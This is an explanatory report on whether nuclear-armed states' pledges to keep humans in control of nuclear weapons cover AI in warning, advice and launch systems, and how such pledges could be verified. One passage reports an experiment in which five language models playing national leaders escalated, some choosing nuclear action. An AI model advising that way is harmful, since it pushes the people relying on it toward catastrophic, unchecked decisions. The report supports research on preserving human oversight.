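# Nuclear-armed states' declarations on AI and human control: what they assure and how they could be verified

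## How a nuclear order is made and where AI can enter

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the first five, known to diplomats as the P5, as nuclear-weapon states. Since 2022 the P5, India and Pakistan have stated, in differing words, that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them, even as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence. The Arms Control Association (2026), in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, describes a broad but loose consensus without agreed definitions.

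Such statements are part of declaratory policy, which is what a government tells the world about when and how it would use its nuclear weapons. China and India, for instance, both declare that they will not use them first. Declaratory policy is separate from war plans and equipment, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Governments also withhold information deliberately. The United States does not publish its overall strategy for responding to a nuclear attack because it believes that an adversary who has to guess is less likely to try a surprise strike (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*).

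A declaration is a public statement, and it has no legal force unless its text gives it some. Assurance is the confidence another state can reasonably draw from it, which may be considerable or close to nil. Verification means gathering evidence that lets the other state judge whether the declaring state is keeping its word. If Beijing declares that only a person can order a Chinese launch, Washington's assurance depends on what it already believes about Chinese command posts. To verify the claim, Washington would have to learn something about what happens inside those posts. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear arms control has relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that let inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty tell a banned missile from a permitted one.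 Verification is unusually hard with AI because nobody has a comparable instrument for software.

All these declarations concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the order to the forces. Only the American system has a detailed public description, so it serves as the example here. Other states' systems are opaque and differ a good deal (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). The American system has more than 250 components (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). It has to meet two competing demands, that a presidential launch order always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one.

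### The minutes available

Much of the worry about AI comes from how little time a leader may have to decide. Under a posture of launch on warning, a state can retaliate after its sensors detect an attack and before the incoming warheads land. This lets missiles in fixed silos leave before the attack can destroy them, but the leader has to decide on sensor data alone. Hays puts the warning at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. The leader gets only part of that time, because detecting and assessing the attack takes the first minutes and getting the order to the crews takes the last.

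Sources use the term "launch under attack" inconsistently. Hays uses it for retaliation that waits for the first detonations. According to Su and colleagues, the US departments of Defense and State tend to use it for a launch before any detonation, on warning from several independent sensors, which is what most people mean by launch on warning. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about how heavily it would rely on this option. US officials say that China may be moving towards it too, and Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese rocket-force officer, Yang Chengjun, who in 2020 put China's reaction time at "within a few minutes". Neighbouring states have less time to react. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that his country had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear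 warhead.

### From detection to launch

If Russia launched missiles from silos, American infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland would then track the missiles in mid-flight. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, and by the 1970s US satellites were automatically recognising the infrared signature of a missile plume. A machine-learning model could better distinguish a real launch from space debris or a solar reflection. According to Hays, the US Space Force is exploring AI for combining sensor data, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in a cluttered scene. Neither example shows that a trained model is running in the certified warning system, and the Pentagon keeps its rules for certifying NC3 equipment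 secret.

At the assessment stage, people judge whether the signal is an attack. The US system uses "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as relying on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. A single source can give a false alarm, as in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In the US, officers hold a series of conferences, from a first look at the warning data to a missile attack conference if the evidence of an attack grows stronger. When a training tape at the North American air defence command set off a false alarm in 1979, the process stopped before a missile attack conference.

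AI could help here by merging the data faster and more clearly, which might leave more time for more people to confer. It could also report a false alarm with great confidence. Su and colleagues add that there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train a model. If one model combined the satellite and radar data before any officer saw either, the officer would see a single judgement instead of two separate sources, and the two-source rule would lose much of its protective value. This last problem is conjecture, since no government has published such a design.

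The next stage is advice to the leader. Secure links connect the President with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, the headquarters in Omaha that runs US nuclear forces. The options come from a library of prepared plans, which planners can adapt to the crisis. Software could rank those options, draft new ones or simulate how Moscow would respond. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. According to Hays, Washington has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications. The United States has stated an aim and done some exploration, but no system that advises a president on nuclear use has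 been publicly identified.

The advice such a system would give is also uncertain. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models play national leaders. All five escalated, and most chose violent or nuclear action in at least rare cases. Those models are now old and the setting was a game, so the result is weak evidence of how a real advisory tool would behave, but it is a reason to test any such tool rigorously. Even a good tool would leave the problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

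The US President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds the war plans and secure communications equipment. The President proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and selects an option. There is no public evidence that AI plays any part in this step. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a presidential decision on nuclear use.

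The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. These include satellites, ordinary military radio and E-6B aircraft, which trail long antennas to send very-low-frequency signals that can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people have to act together. Most US weapons also have electronic locks that stay shut without an authorised code. Commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

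AI could route a nuclear order around jamming or detect a forged one. Related work is documented. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software that defends critical military networks by itself, and according to Hays, the satellites that are to replace the present nuclear communications constellation by the 2030s are designed so that AI can be added later. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could bypass or cut off a key decision-maker, which would shift part of the authority to someone else without anyone having chosen this.

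Claims about how far AI has entered nuclear command systems tend to exceed the evidence. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command systems as well as conventional ones, but names no system. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, likewise states that some NC3 components already use AI. Su and colleagues were more cautious in October 2025, describing China's growing network of warning sensors and India's reported attempt to buy Russian radars but finding that nobody had yet linked AI directly to either. Outside the United States, the public record supports little more than the claim that states are "exploring" these uses.

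### The plan to connect nuclear and conventional command

The best-documented way AI could enter American NC3 is through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon programme for conventional war that aims to link sensors, commanders and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) sets out a cycle of "sense", "make sense" and "act", in which machines pass data directly to one another and AI helps to speed up the commander's decisions. The fourth of its five lines of effort, described in a single sentence that begins "Where appropriate", is to integrate JADC2 with nuclear command and communications.

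Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, was blunter that same month. He told a Senate committee that a "great extent" of overlap between the two was necessary, and that complete separation had never existed and never would, as C4ISRNET reported in *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022). The current hardware supports his point, since the satellites that would carry a nuclear order carry conventional traffic most of the time. JADC2 has since become Combined JADC2, which includes allies, and a description by the military communications association AFCEA still lists the nuclear line of effort among its five.

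GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that after six years this effort was still a concept, that the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation, and that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open. The Pentagon has stated in writing that it intends to connect conventional and nuclear command, but the extent of the connection is unknown. This matters because an AI tool that the Pentagon buys for conventional battle management could come to shape the information that reaches a nuclear conference without anyone deciding to put AI into NC3.

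### Human in, on and out of the loop

Most declarations borrow their language from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association reproduces, a human is in the loop when a person must select and authorise the weapon's specific targets. More broadly, a human is in the loop when an action cannot happen unless a person authorises it. An American nuclear missile, for example, stays in its silo until the President has given an order and two officers have carried it out.

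With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead by itself unless a person stops it. No nuclear-armed state admits to such an arrangement for launch, but a hypothetical example is software that sends a prepared launch order once satellites and radar both indicate an attack, unless an officer cancels it within three minutes. If the officer could not cancel it, the human would be out of the loop. The usual historical comparison is Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order if the leadership was dead.

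Decision-support software detects, sorts, summarises or recommends, and leaves the choice to a person. It is compatible with a human in the loop, and most of the AI uses for warning and advice that American officials discuss publicly are decision support.

### Why rivals care how much of the chain is automatic

A state cares whether its rival keeps people in the chain of nuclear decisions because it would be the target of a mistaken launch. When Oko raised its false alarm in 1983, American cities were safer because an officer in the Soviet chain doubted it. A state that believes its adversary has removed that officer has to treat every fault in the adversary's software as a danger to itself. It may also fear for its own forces, and Su and colleagues describe Chinese and Russian concern that AI will help the United States find mobile missile launchers, which could leave those countries unable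 to retaliate after a first strike. A state with that fear has reason to build more missiles, adopt launch on warning or automate more of its own response, and each of these moves alarms the other side. Some automation could reduce the danger, since better warning software could prevent a false alarm or give a leader more time. But a rival cannot see from outside which kind of software it is facing, and the owner may not want to tell it everything, because some doubt about when and how the owner would retaliate helps to deter an attack.

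## What each nuclear-armed state has promised

A state cannot look inside a rival's command posts, so it has to start from the rival's written statements. The written record is short, and most entries are a single sentence in a longer document about something else. Officials and journalists tend to paraphrase them as stronger commitments than the wording supports.

### The American proposal of 2021

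The current series of statements goes back to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. In January 2021 its draft final report called on the United States to state publicly that "decisions to authorize nuclear weapons employment must only be made by humans", and never by an AI-enabled or autonomous system, as Information Age reported in *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*. The final version of the chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends including the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic public account of its nuclear policy. It also recommends that the United States then press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states for similar statements.

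The commission believed its proposal would leave American practice unchanged, since a Pentagon handbook already required the President's explicit authorisation for nuclear use. It expected that announcing the rule would give competitors less reason to fear a surprise attack launched by an American machine, and that some of them might reciprocate.

The commission conceded that joint pledges "would not be verifiable" but argued that they could still be stabilising, because the states were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does something harmful because it cannot trust the other to refrain. A government has more reason to automate its launch orders if it suspects its rival of doing so than if it is confident that its rival is not. The argument depends on that confidence, which an unverifiable pledge does little to provide. The commission separately recommended strategic talks with Moscow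 and Beijing, and research on ways to verify limits on AI-enabled weapons.

Two of its footnotes narrow the proposal. In one, the commissioners accept that AI should help with early warning and with combining data from several sensors. In the other, they concede that leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order might delegate that task to machines anyway, and that a political agreement would probably not stop them.

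In the same draft report, the commissioners opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because Russian and Chinese commitments to it "likely would be empty ones". They did not explain why a nuclear pledge from the same governments would be worth more. A likely reason is that the nuclear pledge did not require the United States to give up anything it wanted to build, so it would lose little if the other governments' promises were empty.

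### Three texts in 2022

The earliest national text in the Arms Control Association's record is the UK's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, published on 15 June 2022. In it, the government undertook to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The pledge applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for such use. The government reasoned that AI might push a crisis to machine speed, but might also inform leaders better and so make miscalculation less likely. It urged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. Luke Pollard, a defence minister in the Labour government that took office in 2024, later repeated the pledge almost word for word, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*.

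Six weeks after the British strategy, France, the United Kingdom and the United States produced the text that later documents have copied most. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper submitted to the NPT Review Conference in New York that August, they promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. The paper is dated 29 July, so some accounts place it in July and others in August. The pledge is the seventh of nine measures that the three governments suggested the whole conference might endorse. In the fifth, they promised to have procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis.

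The three governments' paper does not mention AI, but *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) counts it among only three state-led initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear weapons. The governments described the pledge as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they too were announcing an existing practice. They also began the paper by condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so Russia was unlikely to sign it.

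The United States followed with its own version in October, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The sentence ends a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch, after assurances that American missiles are not on hair-trigger alert and that the country does not rely on launching under attack. The NSCAI had chosen this document for the pledge, but the published version leaves out the NSCAI's reference to AI.

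### The clause that disappeared in 2023

In February 2023 the US State Department tried to win wider support for the three-state wording by releasing a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference on military AI in The Hague. The draft listed about a dozen practices that any government could endorse. One of them, quoted in DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, was that states should keep human control and involvement in the same critical actions. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated it as a central proposal of the declaration.

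The clause was no longer in the declaration when the United States opened it for endorsement in November 2023. Su and colleagues report that American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion", but they do not identify the allies or the objection. Britain and France had already agreed to the same wording, so the reluctance may have come from other allies, or from unease about including it in a document on AI.

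By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, which contains no promise about nuclear weapons. Press reports from February 2023 describe a nuclear clause that is not in the final text. The declaration is separate from the "call to action" that more than 50 states, including China, agreed to at the same conference in The Hague. Those states undertook in general terms that humans would remain responsible for decisions when armed forces use AI. The hosts had not invited Russia to the conference.

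American officials kept asking for matching pledges. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, France and Britain had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control, and that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*, relaying a Reuters report, summarised the Western position as a promise that only humans, and never AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That wording is close to what the NSCAI had recommended, but it does not appear in any of the three 2022 texts.

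### Congress, Pakistan and China, 2024 and 2025

Congress addressed AI more directly in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. Under that section, AI "should not compromise" the need for positive human actions in carrying out a presidential nuclear order. This is the only promise in the series made in a statute, but it is still worded as a statement of policy, and "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

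That same month the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, and Russia and Pakistan both sent comments in response. Russia's comment, as the Arms Control Association reproduces it, is about weapons in general. Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. It also objected to using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

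Pakistan observed that some states had committed themselves to "retaining meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, and called this a principle that it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". That falls a little short of promising to apply the principle to its own weapons. Pakistan had made its firmest commitment a few months earlier, in September 2024, when it endorsed the outcome document of a summit on military AI in Seoul. The document repeats the 2022 wording of the United States, the United Kingdom and France.

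China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the document. Its main national text is a November 2025 white paper on arms control, in which it called it essential that people bear the final responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", to prevent unauthorised actions. That sentence mentions neither nuclear weapons nor AI, and it does not specify which systems are relevant. The language continues an older Chinese position on military AI in general. Su and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which China proposed that every state create a mechanism for holding people accountable for what military AI systems do. The explicit Chinese statement on the decision to use nuclear weapons is President Xi's joint affirmation with President Biden in Lima in November 2024.

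### The statements of 2026

In February 2026, Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The sentence leaves unclear whether he meant only decisions to use the weapons or also decisions about where to move them and when to put them on alert.

The other new statements came in national reports for the NPT Review Conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026. NPT parties agreed in 2010 that all of them, and the five nuclear-weapon states in particular, should report on how they were carrying out the treaty. Shortly before the conference, Russia, Britain and France had filed their reports but the United States and China had not, according to *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter's reading of the Russian report.

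Russia's report contains its first known statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In the English version quoted by *Messages from Moscow*, Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the country's highest military and political leaders. Russia calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress and reiterates that, under its doctrine, the President decides on the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, working from a machine translation, has "strict oversight" where the newsletter has "strict control". Those are different promises in English, so relying on the sentence requires checking the Russian original.

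The newsletter calls the passage encouraging and reports no known earlier Russian equivalent. The previous autumn, Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states had opposed a General Assembly resolution on the same subject.

In the United States, it was unclear whether the Trump administration stood by a sentence from the Biden years. In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he did not plan a formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term had been "very good", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Pentagon has since been conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", so the 2022 posture review remains the last formal one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

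In the American national report in May, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop, "in all cases", for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, which seems right. The new sentence omits the 2022 policy's reference to "all actions critical to" those decisions, and nothing public indicates whether the drafters meant anything by the omission.

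France has added no new wording to the 2022 commitment that it shares with others. Its national report recalls that commitment in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. This is presumably the report on 2022 to 2026 that France (2025) filed a year early, in March 2025.

While individual governments were writing human control into their own reports, the latest draft of the conference's final document weakened its references to human control and the risks of AI, according to *Analyse TNP 2026* (2026) by ICAN France, the French branch of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons.

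### The record side by side

The table lists these texts roughly by date. It also has separate rows for the Lima meeting and for the statement that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders issued in Shenzhen in November 2026, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

| State | Date | Document | What is to stay under human control | AI in the wording? | Did others join? |
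|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Defence AI strategy | "our nuclear weapons" (political control) | Yes | No, though Britain urged others to follow |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | July 2022 | NPT working paper | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No | Joint text of three states; Pakistan later endorsed the same words at Seoul |
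| United States | October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | The same actions, for the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | No | No |
| United States | February 2023 | Draft Political Declaration | The same actions as in the working paper | In the document, not in the clause | No; the clause was gone before endorsements began |
| United States and others | November 2023 | Final Political Declaration | No nuclear clause | Yes, on military AI in general | 58 states by November 2024 |
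| United States, China | November 2024 | Leaders' meeting, Lima | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | In a separate point on military AI | Joint affirmation by two states |
| United States (Congress) | December 2024 | Section 1638, defence act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the President's decisions on nuclear use | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | After December 2024 | Reply to UN resolution 79/239 | Decisions on nuclear use | In the resolution's subject, not in the sentence | No, though Pakistan urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle |
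| France | March 2025 (probable) | NPT national report | Refers back to the 2022 working paper | Not in the 2022 wording | No |
| China | November 2025 | White paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems" | Not in the sentence | No |
| India | February 2026 | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not in the sentence | No |
| Russia | By April 2026 | NPT national report | "the field of nuclear weapons" (decisive human involvement) | No, only "technological progress" | No |
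| United States | May 2026 | NPT national report | Informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Not in the sentence | No |
| United States, Russia, China | November 2026 | Leaders' statement, Shenzhen | Nothing in the passage on nuclear risks, which promises a dialogue | Not in that passage | Joint statement by three states |

All five NPT nuclear-weapon states, India and Pakistan have made public statements on human control. Apart from joint wording by the United States, Britain and France, each government has used its own terms. Britain promises human control of the weapons, India promises human control of decisions about them, and Russia promises human involvement in a whole "field". Only the British strategy and section 1638 mention AI in the sentence that makes the commitment.

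There is little evidence that American lobbying changed anyone's policy, although the NSCAI made its recommendation in 2021, Dean repeated the request in May 2024, and both China and Russia had made some statement by 2026. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, drew on confidential meetings with experts from all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, held before Beijing or Moscow had published a statement of this kind. She found that all five states already stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions, but that it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. The Western texts also describe a standing practice. The main change since 2022 is that governments are more willing to write the principle down, which gives other governments something to quote back but little information about equipment or procedures.

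Israel and North Korea, two of the nine nuclear-armed states, are missing from the table. The Arms Control Association's record, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for either. Both governments may have spoken on the subject elsewhere, but a claim that "all nuclear-armed states" have accepted human control would need evidence from both.

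## Choosing the words: what a promise of human control covers and what it leaves out

The drafter of a promise of human control must first choose what humans will control, such as a decision, a set of actions, or the weapons themselves, because that choice determines which machines the promise restricts. Most existing wording fits one of four options.

### Four objects, from narrow to wide

The narrowest promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima. Rivals can agree on it because neither has to change any equipment or reveal any procedure. But it leaves out the warnings and advice that lead up to the decision and the orders that follow it. It also does not specify when the human has to decide. If a leader switches on an automatic retaliation system in a crisis, and the system fires an hour after the leader dies, the government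 could still claim that a human made the decision.

A promise of human control can also leave out how long it will last. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakaev, called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because nobody had fully studied the technology. Su and colleagues cite the remark as a sign that Russia treats nuclear weapons differently from conventional ones. Karakaev's assessment could change as the technology improves, so a drafter who wants a lasting commitment has to state explicitly that it will last.

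A wider promise also covers execution, meaning the steps between the order and the launch. Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal 2025 is about execution. Such wording rules out software that issues a launch order by itself, but the drafter has to settle how many people must take part in execution. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a new Russian command system designed to send orders directly to missile launchers. If the promise requires a person at every step, Russia might have to alter that system. If one person at the start is enough, the promise adds little to the narrow one. The drafter also has to settle where execution ends. Commanders cannot recall an intercontinental missile, so a promise of human control throughout the flight would rule out every such missile.

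The third object is "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision, the wording that France, the United Kingdom and the United States used in 2022. It clearly covers warning and advice, the stages where states are most likely to use AI. Its weak point is the word "critical". Su and colleagues note that no state has fully explained which actions must stay under human control, so a government could argue that a warning algorithm is not critical because officers review its output, or that a summary is not critical because the president also has advisers.

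The American report of May 2026 left out the phrase "all actions critical to", a small change that matters a great deal to what the promise covers. The government can no longer claim that an action is exempt because it isn't critical. But with "all" gone too, having one person somewhere in the process of informing the President might be enough to keep the promise.

The widest promise covers all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). With this wording, the drafter need not separate critical functions from the rest, but a literal promise of human control over every function would prohibit much existing practice. Saltini found that nuclear-weapon states had used rule-based AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people, in these systems since the Cold War. She also found that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states saw value in AI for early warning, decision support and secure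 communications.

For this reason, broad promises tend to include a qualifying adjective. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome called in July 2026 for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. "Reckless" has the same problem as "critical", because each government would decide for itself what the word covers. Saltini proposed a moratorium on high-risk models only, with a scoring system to identify them. This would replace the adjective with a test, but the five governments would first have to agree on the scores.

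### What is known about Perimeter

Five systems show how the four wordings differ in practice: an AI classifier that labels satellite and radar detections as an attack or a false alarm, a language model that condenses intelligence reports for the leader, an AI planner that matches weapons to targets, a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, and a nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicle that navigates and attacks by itself. Perimeter needs a fuller description because popular accounts of it go well beyond the evidence.

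Perimeter is a backup system for sending launch orders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that its command missiles deliver the launch order directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. According to Ryabikhin, it entered service in 1986, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed that it was still on duty.

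In Podvig's reconstruction, the Soviet system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order in peacetime. If the warning system reported an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command". This opened the communication channels and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing the preliminary command was not prohibitively high, because it was not itself a launch order.

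The dispute is over who, or what, would then send the launch order. RAND, the American research organisation, describes Russia's "Dead Hand" as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports that the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed former Soviet arms officials and concluded that the Soviet Union had built a machine to guarantee retaliation.

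Podvig maintains that the Soviet Union never built an automatic Dead Hand and that people confuse it with Perimeter. His main evidence, presented in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), is a 1985 internal document by Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official in charge of the military industry. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, the top command would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary. If a senior official was still lobbying for such a system in 1985, it probably did not exist then, but the document is weaker evidence about later years.

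In his 2025 paper Podvig concludes that the idea never won enough support and that the Soviet command system never operated in this mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. He adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post would have had. RAND's description would partly fit such a crew, who would also be acting without real-time commands from national leaders, so the two accounts differ mainly over the word "automated".

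There is no good evidence that Perimeter uses AI. Ryabikhin repeats "unconfirmed information" that its central component is AI software, but he warns that what is known about the system comes from rumours, mostly in Western media.

The preliminary command matters to a drafter because Moscow could count it as "the decision to use nuclear weapons", automate every later step and still keep the narrowest promise.

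### Testing the four wordings

The table shows whether each wording, on its most natural reading, would allow each system to work without a person checking its output before it takes effect. No government has published its own answers.

| System, with no human check | The decision | The decision and its execution | All actions critical to informing and executing it | The whole of NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
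| AI classifier in early warning | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited if "critical" | Prohibited |
| Language model that summarises intelligence for the leader | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited if "critical", which a government could easily deny | Prohibited |
| AI target planner | Allowed if the leader chooses the option | Allowed before the order, prohibited if it changes targets afterwards | Prohibited if "critical" | Prohibited |
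| Perimeter-type system that sends launch orders automatically | Unclear, because switching it on may count as the decision | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Autonomous nuclear-armed vehicle | Prohibited only if the vehicle decides whether to attack | Prohibited if execution continues after the vehicle departs | Prohibited if execution continues after the vehicle departs | Unclear, because the vehicle is a weapon and not part of NC3 |

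The narrowest wording does not clearly prohibit an automatic doomsday machine, which is probably the first thing most people would expect it to prohibit. The widest wording covers NC3, but NC3 ends where the order reaches the forces, so the promise may not apply to a weapon that makes its own choices after launch. Members of the US Congress addressed that gap in 2023 with a bill to deny funds for launching a nuclear weapon "using an autonomous weapons system". Su and colleagues cite the bill as a possible model. Under any of the four wordings, a drafter who wants to cover such weapons should name them.

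The early-warning case is the least hypothetical. Ryabikhin reports that the designers of Oko, the Soviet warning satellites, first planned to give operators a visual channel alongside the automatic one, but that the visual channel was later removed. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. In the system Ryabikhin describes, the threat level passes upward automatically, while the operator reports the alarm over a separate channel and can argue that it is false.

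That puts the human on the loop, at least for the warning. Podvig says only that some alarms, such as one for a massive launch, may pass upward before lower command centres have evaluated them. Neither account shows how Russia's newer satellites work. The arrangement would fit a promise that covers only the decision. Whether it also fits the 2022 formula of the three Western states depends on whether sending an alarm to the General Staff is a "critical" action.

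### Keeping the promise while the machine judges

A state can fully keep any of these promises and still leave the judgement to software. Suppose a president has six minutes to decide, and a screen reports an attack with 98 per cent confidence and recommends one response. The president approves it. A human was in the loop and had full authority, but contributed very little unless they had some reason to doubt the screen, time to act on that doubt and another source to consult.

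Faster assessment by AI helps the leader only if the armed forces leave the saved minutes for deliberation instead of using them to launch sooner. Another source of information must be independent to be useful. In two tabletop exercises that Saltini describes, experts played out crises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command. They stressed the value of separate warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data. Many preferred traditional systems to AI, though younger participants tended to trust AI more. Participants also accepted AI advice more readily when it matched what they already believed. Saltini gives no counts, so these are impressions from a small group.

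Better measurements exist for automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

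In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

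Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot prove it, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct while practising, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

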